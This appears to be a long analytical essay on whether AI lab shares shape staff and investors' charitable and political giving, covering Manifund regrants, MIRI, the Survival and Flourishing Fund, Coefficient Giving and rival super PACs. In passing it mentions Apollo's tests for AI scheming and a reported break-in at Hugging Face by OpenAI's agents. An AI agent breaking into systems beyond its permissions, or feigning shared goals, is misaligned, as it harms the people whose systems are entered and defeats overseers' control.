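Even if shares had no effect on anyone's judgement, the way the money arose would still favour one side. If, of ten equally thoughtful people in 2020, five had joined Anthropic and five had thought that nobody should build frontier models, only the first five would now have fortunes to give away. Anthropic's success gave its founders' view of safety far more money than the opposing view, although it proved them right about the demand for AI, not about safety.

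Donors who all made the same bet may also share the same mistakes. Some critics think that since their time at OpenAI, the founders have been speeding up AI development in the mistaken belief that they were making it safer. If so, sincere donors would repeat the error even without a financial incentive, and having many donors would offer little protection against it. When any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average opinion of n equally accurate people is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an assumption, the average opinion of 100 donors, or even 1,000, would be about as reliable as that of 3.3 independent people.

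## Where research money linked to lab shares has gone so far

Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged stock worth well over $100 billion, but almost none have publicly named an outside safety group that received their money. The public knows much more about grants that lab employees chose but other people funded. It knows most about the grants of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two outside investors in Anthropic who fund most of the AI safety field.

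### Grants that lab employees chose

Lab staff made many of their recorded funding choices through Manifund. Since 2023 it has given selected people, called regrantors, a budget to spend on AI safety as they see fit, and it publishes each grant. For 2025 Manifund offered each regrantor at least $100,000. These grants show what lab employees consider worth funding, but because the money comes from Manifund's donors, they don't show what the employees would do with their own shares.

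The table lists the largest of these grants and the few gifts that current and recently departed lab staff made with their own money. Information on the early grants comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, and information on the later ones from its *Where regrantors give*.

| Who chose | Date | Recipient and work | Sum | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) and three others | August 2023 | Timaeus: mathematical study of how models change during training | $143,000 | Manifund's |
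| Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) and one other | August to December 2023 | Apollo Research: tests for scheming by AI models | $335,000 | Manifund's |
| Evan Hubinger and Joel Becker (then outside the labs) | September 2023 to August 2024 | ChinaTalk: journalism about China and technology | $38,000 | Manifund's |
| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | June 2025 | Asterisk's AI blogging fellowship | $60,000 | Manifund's |
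| Neel Nanda | February 2026 | Forethought: strategy for a world with superintelligent AI | $200,000 | Manifund's |
| Ethan Perez (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Forethought | $100,000 | Manifund's |
| Ethan Perez | March 2026 | Transluce: tools for overseeing AI | $10,000 | Manifund's |
| Richard Ngo (formerly OpenAI) | 2025 | Mostly theory, conferences and community projects | $360,000 | His own |
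| János Kramár (Google DeepMind) | December 2025 | MIRI: campaigning against the race to superintelligence | About $5,000 or more | His own |

Only the Apollo grant closely matches the labs' own research. Apollo tests whether models pretend to share their overseers' goals while pursuing others, and it has examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Timaeus also studies real models, but it relies on a branch of mathematics that few people at the labs were using in 2023. Forethought mostly writes about strategy and runs few experiments.

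Perez wrote that he funded Forethought because its work had been one of the biggest influences on his own safety research and had opened up areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered. An outside funder might not have known that, which gives some support to the case for inside knowledge. His reason also suggests a subtler bias, in which lab employees fund outsiders whose ideas are useful inside the lab, whatever methods those outsiders use.

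According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd also funded Timaeus from their own budgets, partly because Hubinger had endorsed it. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its $143,000, had it been a stake in a startup, would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That figure measures how well the regrantors anticipated what the field's largest funder would like, not how much they made AI safer.

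### Do lab employees choose differently?

Manifund's latest funding cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, allows a small version of the comparison-group test. Nanda and Perez, who worked at labs, assigned about $560,000. About $116,000 of that (21%) went to lab-style research, if the category includes evaluations, interpretability tools and other experiments on models. The other regrantors, excluding Ngo and Becker, assigned about $950,000, and the share that went to lab-style research was about 3 percentage points lower, at 18% (about $172,000).

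Some project titles are hard to classify. If all the doubtful ones are counted as lab-style, the lab-style share rises to 24% for Nanda and Perez and 28% for the others, so Nanda and Perez then fall 4 points below the others. Either way, the difference is too small to mean much.

This sample cannot settle the question, because the result depends on whether Becker counts as a lab employee or an outsider. He assigned about $351,000, of which roughly $209,000 went to lab-style work, if that includes $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney. He worked at the evaluator METR when the cycle began, but Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* says he now works at Anthropic. The lean is plus 18 points if he is counted as a lab employee and minus 9 if he is counted as an outsider.

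The sample has other weaknesses too. Nanda accounts for four-fifths of the lab employees' total, and DeepMind staff typically hold shares in Alphabet, which has many other sources of profit. Regrantors also look for projects that big funders have missed. Nanda said he funded the blogging fellowship because it had been overlooked, so his grants may be a poor guide to how he would spend a fortune.

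Neither of the lab employees, Nanda and Perez, funded a campaign to restrain the labs during this cycle. Kidd, an outsider who helps to run a training programme for safety researchers, gave $5,000 to Evitable, one of the critical groups that Transformer expected Anthropic money to avoid, and $10,000 to a campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China. Those two grants were under 2% of what the outsiders gave. At the same rate, Nanda and Perez would have given such campaigns about $9,000 between them, so the fact that they gave nothing is only weak evidence of reluctance.

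Better evidence may come soon from Manifund, which publishes its grants. It wrote that many of its best regrantors had been lab employees with good taste but no cash. Now that they can sell shares, Manifund is asking them to pay for part of their own budgets, which would link a named employee's own money to named projects. It has tried this with a microgrants programme run by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher.

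### Who pays for MIRI

A gift to MIRI is a stronger test than a gift to Forethought, because MIRI wants to stop the labs' race. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, but MIRI (2025) said it had since turned to warning about superintelligence. Its donor list is therefore a good place to look for lab employees who fund their employers' opponents.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* names fewer than 200 of its 4,813 donors, because it includes only people who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. The list includes no Anthropic co-founders. Kramár appears with a lifetime total of $47,424, which includes matching funds. His DeepMind colleague Victoria Krakovna appears with $33,104 and Ngo with $10,055, but MIRI classes both as past donors, meaning they have given little or nothing in the last five years. Their donations therefore show support for MIRI's old research more than for its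 current campaign.

A person missing from the list may still have donated. Moskovitz isn't on it, although MIRI thanked him for $10 million in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI also received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor who approached it in January 2026. That donor could be a lab employee, a cryptocurrency investor or another wealthy person.

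The same announcement shows where the rest of MIRI's recent money came from:

- About 350 individuals gave $1.8 million during the December 2025 fundraiser.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, matched $1.6 million of that.
- Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave $12.9 million between them.

Of the $16.3 million total, Moskovitz and Tallinn's fund supplied $11.6 million, or 71%. So most of the new money for MIRI, a leading opponent of the race to superintelligence, came from two early investors in Anthropic. Not all investors in labs refuse to fund the labs' critics, so such a refusal can't be the whole reason lab employees don't support MIRI publicly.

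### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. By then he had worried about AI for years and was already a MIRI donor. His fund's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, certification of data centres, committees that could veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. Several of these would place binding constraints on Anthropic, whose shares he bought.

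The fund's grant process reduces the influence of Tallinn's Anthropic stake but doesn't remove it. Outside evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn rates how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software then combines the estimates and ratings to propose an amount for each applicant. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

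The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the EA Forum, found that about $29 million of this was for AI. The grant list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* does not look like the portfolio of someone protecting a lab:

| Kind of work | Examples | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and conceptual theory | Principles of Intelligence, Alignment of Complex Systems, Sam Eisenstat's research programme | About $4.1 million |
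| Evaluations, experiments and training for researchers | Palisade Research, FAR AI, METR | About $3.3 million |
| Forecasts of rapid AI progress | AI Futures Project | $2.0 million |
| Polling and policy | AI Policy Institute | $1.6 million |
| Campaigning against the race to superintelligence | MIRI | $1.6 million |

The split between theory and experiment is imprecise, because Principles of Intelligence and Alignment of Complex Systems both do some work with real models. Without those two, the theory total falls to about $2.4 million. Even so, theory received a far larger share than a donor who simply wanted to support the labs' research agenda would have given it. The largest recommendation went to the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI who refused to sign the company's exit agreement.

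Support for groups that campaign openly for a pause is harder to find. PauseAI US names the fund as a supporter, but neither it nor ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits, is on the 2025 list. PauseAI US titled one appeal for donations on Manifund "SFF main round did us dirty!" The fund says its list covers most of the final recommendations, so a group missing from it may still have received money. But MIRI evidently found it easier than these campaign groups to get Tallinn's money in 2025.

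The 2026 round was bigger, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder. The fund recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The round was also more contentious, with a backlash after some applications that evaluators wanted to support were unsuccessful. The organisation that runs the process said it would not work with people who spread calls for violence, or recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

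A funder that owned no shares could reasonably adopt that rule. But campaigners are more likely than interpretability researchers to break it, so it could reduce support for the labs' fiercest critics even if nobody considered Anthropic's share price. The organisation now also asks a panel of outside groups for advice on disputed grants, though the panel cannot block them.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

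Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder. In 2025, its technical grants more than tripled, to over $140 million, and its technical team roughly tripled too. Staff judged that the grants did about as much good per dollar as before, so a shortage of grant evaluators had probably limited spending more than a shortage of good projects.

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, including governance, training and related work. It expects about $1 billion in 2026, though that figure also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The largest recent grants include the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood studies AI control, which is also on Anthropic's research list. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face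 by OpenAI's agents, so lab-style research can include close scrutiny of a lab.

What Coefficient Giving won't fund has also shaped the field. Ben Todd reported in January 2025 that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work:

- many think tanks that lean Republican
- research on whether digital minds could be conscious
- groups associated with the rationalist community, including MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong
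- many think tanks outside the United States, which were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence

Some of these decisions hurt critics of the labs, but a wish to protect Anthropic doesn't explain the whole list well. Refusing to study digital minds doesn't raise a lab's share price, and Anthropic lists model welfare among its research priorities. Concern for the foundation's reputation explains the list better. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, blamed political and institutional constraints for its loss of funding. Coefficient Giving has told other donors that the grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because they include good projects that Good Ventures is badly placed to support.

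Moskovitz has since paid for some of that work in other ways. Besides his $10 million for MIRI and his $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, he offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund that LessWrong's operators run. The fund's evaluators include MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The order of events is at least consistent with the financial explanation. Good Ventures withdrew from MIRI while Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic stake, and his $10 million gift came after they had moved the stake into a nonprofit. But by 2026 MIRI had also become a campaign group with a bestselling book, and Moskovitz may have liked it better that way. He may also have been more willing to risk his own reputation than Coefficient Giving's. One donor's change of course is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

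Moving the stake may not have ended the conflict of interest. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received it. If they can influence how that nonprofit spends its money, a fall in Anthropic's share price would still leave less money for causes they care about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both still "pretty leveraged into AI", though he is guessing as an outsider.

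In October 2026 Coefficient Giving described a stricter rule for new investments. When it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, they will by default give the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither organisation has a financial interest in companies that AI policy would affect. Someone who cares about malaria would still have a weaker version of the same incentive, because the rule ties the budget for malaria nets to the success of AI companies.

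Moskovitz and Tuna have funded both lab-style research and its critics, but in very different amounts. The Resolution grant alone was 16 times the size of Moskovitz's gift to MIRI.

### The companies' own grants

The labs and the OpenAI Foundation also fund outside safety work, and these grants are evidence about the institutions rather than about individual donors.

The OpenAI Foundation has named hardly any recipients of its safety money. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, and it offers no way for safety groups to apply. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI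 safety in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that will pay for research on AI models until the list is published.

The foundation has been much more open about its community grants. On 1 October it named all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for social services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Recipients don't have to use any AI products, including OpenAI's. The foundation could presumably name its safety grantees too, unless those agreements are still unsigned.

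Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn, to support outside research. The fund has had just over $10 million to spend. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one of its aims is to make independent, standardised evaluations possible. This fits the labs' own approach to safety, as one would expect from a fund they created. The fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

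Lab money has also reached theorists. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. Its 60 grants include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. The institute says they are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, which is very different from a typical lab experiment. Because a government institute runs the project, the grant shows only that the companies were willing to fund a broad programme, and they might not have chosen this subject themselves.

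### How much of the new money is for AI safety

Nobody has published a reliable survey of what Anthropic's staff want to fund, but some of the money will certainly go to other causes. Pollard's report on the listing mentions a US Treasury statement that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that he saw a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

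Coefficient Giving is a rough guide to how effective altruists at Anthropic might give, because its staff share many of their interests. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which $409 million, or at most about 40%, went to AI and related risks. It also gives heavily to global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, about as much as it planned to spend on catastrophic risks that year.

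Everything beyond this point is a forecast. Staff pledges and Anthropic's match were worth about $76 billion at $95 a share. If donors paid out 5% of that each year, charities would receive $3.8 billion annually. The amount for AI safety would then depend on how donors divide it:

| Share for AI safety | Forecast per year | The same after an 80% fall in Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380 million | $76 million |
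| 40%, as at Coefficient Giving | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| 70% | $2.7 billion | $530 million |

For comparison, Manifund's estimates for the main safety funders total about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. At Coefficient Giving's 40%, staff money could nearly match what existing funders expect to give in 2026, without any contribution from the founders. Even at 10%, it would exceed what any safety funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

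Chen raises the risk, covered in the last column, that the leading labs could lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude, Anthropic's own model, put the chance at 10%, but this person would have guessed higher. Such a crash would hurt several safety funders at once, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and the OpenAI Foundation may all depend on the value of AI companies.

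Some forecasts are much larger. Stan wrote of a next wave of $40 billion a year. It depends on two stock-market listings, one of which has since happened. Safety groups could spend only a small part of that money soon, but even 5% of it would be $2 billion a year, more than all the main funders expect to give them in 2026.

The legal form of the gifts will also affect what they pay for. Most pledged shares go into donor-advised funds, which generally give only to charities, and American charities can do only limited lobbying. Employees who want to support a lobbying group usually have to use other money, without the company match. This favours research over campaigning, even among donors who would rather fund both, and would do so at any company with the same kind of programme. Gifts to politicians and political committees come from personal money and appear in separate public records.

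### The missing baseline

Safety donors without lab shares are scarce. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $444 million in 2025, or 78% of Manifund's total for the field. Most of that money came from people who have invested in Anthropic themselves, so they are a poor baseline for comparison with donors who hold lab shares.

The two funders also differ too much to serve as one baseline. On Tallinn's 2025 list, theory groups received more than evaluators and experimental researchers, while Coefficient Giving has put very large sums into technical groups such as Redwood. An employee who split a safety budget evenly between theory and experiments would seem to favour theory when compared with Coefficient Giving, but experiments when compared with Tallinn.

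Some large donors have no known stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has given MIRI $5.4 million and once gave $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to replace people with AI. In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to safety work that includes international agreements and how to verify them. Both would make good comparison donors if their other investments don't rise and fall with the labs' valuations, but they differ from Anthropic's engineers in many ways besides their shares.

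Money given through advisers and pooled funds is even harder to trace. Longview Philanthropy moved about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, mostly by advising wealthy donors whom it doesn't name. The first funders of Lightcone Commons tentatively offered about $24 million, including at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. The fund now expects to grant about $45 million in its first round and hasn't said who supplied the difference. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, so its grants, which it expects to reach about $100 million in 2026, can be compared with those funded by lab staff.

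The $360,000 that Ngo gave is the only large sum on record that a named person has given to safety work from lab shares. An early forecast put yearly giving to all causes by Anthropic's donors alone at $90 million. If lab staff gave that much to safety in 2025, Ngo's gifts would be 0.4% of it, and hardly any of his money went to lab-style research. The share of staff giving that went to such research could therefore be anything from almost zero to more than 99%. Unnamed employees also supported AVERI and Encode, but neither group has said how much they gave, so their gifts don't narrow that range.

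## Whether staff political donations follow the employer

Most charitable grants from lab shares are hidden, but American campaigns and political committees must report who their donors are and where they work. Political donations are therefore the best public test of whether employees follow their employer. In June 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive helped fund opposite sides of the same primary election, so outsiders can see which side each company's employees gave to.

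### What the federal records cover

Campaigns and committees report donations to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), normally listing each donor's name, employer and occupation, and the date and amount. A person may give a candidate up to $3,500 for a primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A person may give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

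These gifts bring no tax deduction or company match, so the records show what people will pay for when nobody subsidises the choice. But the records have several gaps:

- Donors who give a committee less than $200 in total don't appear.
- Some entries name the wrong employer. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found $17,500 listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.
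- Gifts to candidates for state office appear only in state records.
- Some nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, may lobby and do some election work without naming their donors.
- No entry reveals whether the donor owns lab shares.

Transformer also tracks AI money in federal elections. Its tracker groups donors by the employer they list, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so a lab's total will usually leave out former employees who have kept their shares.

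### Two rival networks

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025 with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing and would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. The network says it supports federal rules. Transformer's *Leading the Future* reports that the network's main super PAC had received $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, more than 99% of it from four people: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each. The Brockmans have pledged another $25 million, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

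OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Employees had questioned the company's global affairs chief about the network at a meeting the month before.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, leads the opposing side. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February (Anthropic, 2026) and gave another $20 million in July. According to Axios (2026), the group has ties to three super PACs that back candidates across the political spectrum: Public First, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy PAC and the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values.

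Anthropic lets its donations pay for public education and policy work but not for election campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that many people had missed this condition. It probably matters less than it appears, because each dollar Anthropic gives for education can free another donor's dollar for elections.

Most of Public First Action's money seems to have come from donors other than Anthropic. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Transformer calculated from the super PACs' filings that at least $5.5 million of the nonprofit's money must have come from donors it had not named (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). Brad Carson,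 who helps to lead the network, has said its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lab staff may therefore have given much more than the FEC's records show. The same could be true on the other side, since Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that also hides its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics.

The two networks spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat than on any other race. Alex Bores, who narrowly lost that primary, is a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. Fearn reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and that groups favouring safeguards spent more than $19 million for him.

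### Mission Local's comparison of the labs

In August, Brandon Pho and Kelly Waldron of Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published a comparison of giving by leaders and employees at each lab. They added up gifts by employer and recipient, using federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table covers employees only. The $5,000 figure comes from Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), and the other figures are Mission Local's.

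| Recipient | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Campaign of Scott Wiener, a California legislator who wrote AI safety bills | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $790,000 from one person | $200,000 from one person |
| Public First | $2.2 million from five people | $5,000 from one person |
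| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for stricter AI rules | None reported | $205,000 from two people |

Leaders and staff were on the same side at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, but not at OpenAI. Pho and Waldron found that no OpenAI employee had matched the Brockmans' giving, and that the top employee donors had donated to the campaign the company's president was trying to defeat. The Brockmans gave a total of $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Sam Altman gave just $7,000, to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced an AI security bill. OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

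More people at Anthropic than at OpenAI gave to Bores, but the average amount per donor was similar, at about $5,600 for Anthropic and $5,400 for OpenAI.

This is evidence against the idea that shares drive ordinary employees' giving. OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees own stock in different companies, and OpenAI's president had made clear what he thought was in the industry's interests, yet both groups supported the same candidates. A shared belief that AI is dangerous explains this better than loyalty to either employer does. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing". She added that the donors were a subset of workers with strong political opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs.

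Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 each to Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, about two-thirds of the $589,000 in the table's OpenAI column. Fearn reports that Cerón Uribe thought four years of safety research might be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Later disclosures added more donors but little more money. By mid-July, seven current employees had given Guardrails Alliance a total of just over $215,000.

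Counting dollars instead of people also reverses the result. The Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future is about 42 times what OpenAI's employees gave to the recipients in the table. We would expect this pattern if shares influence founders much more than ordinary staff because founders have more to lose. But Brockman is only one founder, and he may sincerely believe that strict rules would do harm.

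Opposing Brockman is also different from opposing OpenAI. The company says it supports strong safety standards, and it could follow a law like the RAISE Act without slowing down. An employee who wanted to protect the share price could therefore support Bores with little risk. The employees departed further from OpenAI's position on state laws. Public First Action opposes a federal override of those laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards, while OpenAI has pushed hard for an override.

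### How employees usually give

Employees at large American companies tend to give to the same candidates as their chief executive. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2020), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, compared chief executives' federal donations with their employees'. Candidates whom the chief executive supported received about three times as much from employees as other candidates did. Some of that could be because people with similar politics choose the same company. But the relationship also held when the chief executive changed, including through retirement or death, which suggests that chief executives have some influence on their employees' donations.

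Anthropic fits this pattern, but OpenAI's president, Brockman, does not. He isn't the chief executive, though, and OpenAI's staff did give to Altman's one listed candidate. Anthropic's case is ambiguous because its employees may have followed Amodei or joined the company because they already agreed with him.

The same study found that share prices rose more when candidates backed by chief executives won than when those backed by employees did. Executives' donations therefore seem to serve shareholders better than employees' donations. Lab employees own far more stock than most workers, so the finding may apply less to them.

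Employees can also withdraw their support. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, found that donors to company political committees gave less after their committee gave to the party they opposed. Anthropic started such a committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and Transformer expected it to support candidates from both parties. If it gives heavily to Republicans, its receipts will show how willing Democratic-leaning employees are to keep donating to it.

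A better test would be to follow people who change labs. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026, joined from OpenAI in 2024, and several other donors have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. If their giving changed with their employer, the workplace would be the likely cause. But few candidates campaigned on AI before 2025, so researchers would have to track people who move from now on.

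### What Anthropic's employees gave

News outlets disagreed about how many employees had joined Amodei in giving to Public First. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), a machine-run comparison of the coverage, found totals from $1.26 million to $2.2 million and counted only four donors in its own search. Public First's filing lists five:

| Donor | Date in 2026 | Sum |
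|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | 22 June | $5,000 |

The five employees gave $2,154,900 between them. With Amodei's gift, people at Anthropic supplied 93% of what Public First received that quarter. The super PAC passed $3.3 million to other committees in the same period.

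The four largest employee gifts arrived within four days, and Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000 in the same period. Five people at two companies probably didn't choose that week independently. Someone may have asked them all, or they may have planned it together. Critics worry that lab employees who consult the same few people will fund the same charities, and these dates suggest something similar may happen in politics.

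Amodei had not previously made a political donation as large as the $1 million he gave to a super PAC that supports AI regulation. In 2020, when he was still at OpenAI, he gave $5,000 to a group supporting Joe Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, its tracker page for the company, puts individual gifts to AI-related recipients at $5.29 million by mid-October. Six people gave just over 80% of that: Amodei, Lofgren, Leike, Kravec, Joseph and Daniel Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher who gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. By then employees had given $263,000 to Bores and $202,199 to Wiener. Manny Rutinel, another candidate for Congress, received $191,863, including $7,000 from Joe Carlsmith.

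Anthropic's employees have let the company choose the recipients of only a small part of their money. Its political action committee, AnthroPAC, accepts at most $5,000 a year from each employee and had raised $403,937 by mid-October, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. It had given $198,250 to candidates by 1 December. Two co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, each gave it $5,000.

Google's employees provide a rough comparison, because Alphabet's share price depends much less on frontier AI than Anthropic's does. Transformer lists $274,451 in gifts from them to candidates in AI-related races, and 71% went to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. Those three received 84% of Anthropic employees' direct gifts to candidates on the tracker. The 13-point difference could have little to do with owning shares, because the tracker follows only certain races and many of Google's donors may have given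 for other reasons. Their 46 gifts to Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, averaged only $759.

People in the wider safety community are a closer match for lab employees, because they share many of the same beliefs and friends but don't work at the labs. Transformer's article on direct gifts found that employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours had also given to Bores and Wiener. Transformer gives no totals, so nobody can calculate how far this group's giving leaned towards these candidates, but the gifts show that some people with no lab shares to protect supported them. This fits the view that the lab donors' beliefs came before their wealth.

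### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's co-founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. He had no record of supporting Republicans. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal donations: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a Democrat with wealthy supporters in effective altruism.

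Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February, the company had sued in March, and Amodei met senior White House officials in mid-April. Brown has since acted as a go-between with the administration. Shultz, who is hostile to the company, calls this a conveniently timed rebrand.

The timing suggests that Brown and Valentine were trying to improve Anthropic's relations with the government, and a founder with billions of dollars in shares had good reason to. Brown may also have changed his mind about politics. Either way, his gift to a general Republican fund is poor evidence of his views on AI safety.

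Tom Brown's gift to Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, is harder to interpret. Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026) found the $5,300 donation in state records. Blackburn is a conservative ally of the president, but in 2025 she led the Senate vote to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic also opposed the freeze. Brown could have supported her for her conservative politics or for her position on the freeze.

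Anthropic employees also donated more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). State donations deserve more attention than they have had, because most binding American AI laws have come from the states and a modest sum has more influence there.

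### Whether the recipients want stricter rules than Anthropic does

An Anthropic employee's donation to a candidate who wants AI rules shows independence from the company only if the candidate wants stricter rules than Anthropic does. In July Anthropic (2026) called its June framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". If that was right, no politician had then published a stricter plan for an employee to support.

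The main recipients' best-known laws, Bores's RAISE Act and Wiener's SB 53, are milder than that framework because they mostly require planning and reporting. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, went further than Anthropic wanted, and the company asked for changes in 2024 before cautiously supporting it. But the employees who donated to Wiener did so after Anthropic had backed SB 53, so they weren't clearly defying the company.

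None of the committees on the tracker's Anthropic page exists to campaign for a halt to AI training. This is weak evidence that employees are reluctant to support such a campaign, because the tracker covers only selected committees and few such campaigns may have existed. Employees could also have given to a 501(c)(4) without appearing in any record.

The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill in October allows a better test. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress and was stricter than the draft in several ways. Employees who have donated to the Act's supporters since the leak would be funding support for stricter rules than their company was then proposing. Researchers could soon look for such donations, because campaigns and committees must file their year-end reports by 31 January 2027.

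### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Critics of the labs' political giving accuse Anthropic and its employees of this. Some think they are buying weak rules that the company can easily follow, while others think they are buying rules that will hurt its rivals.

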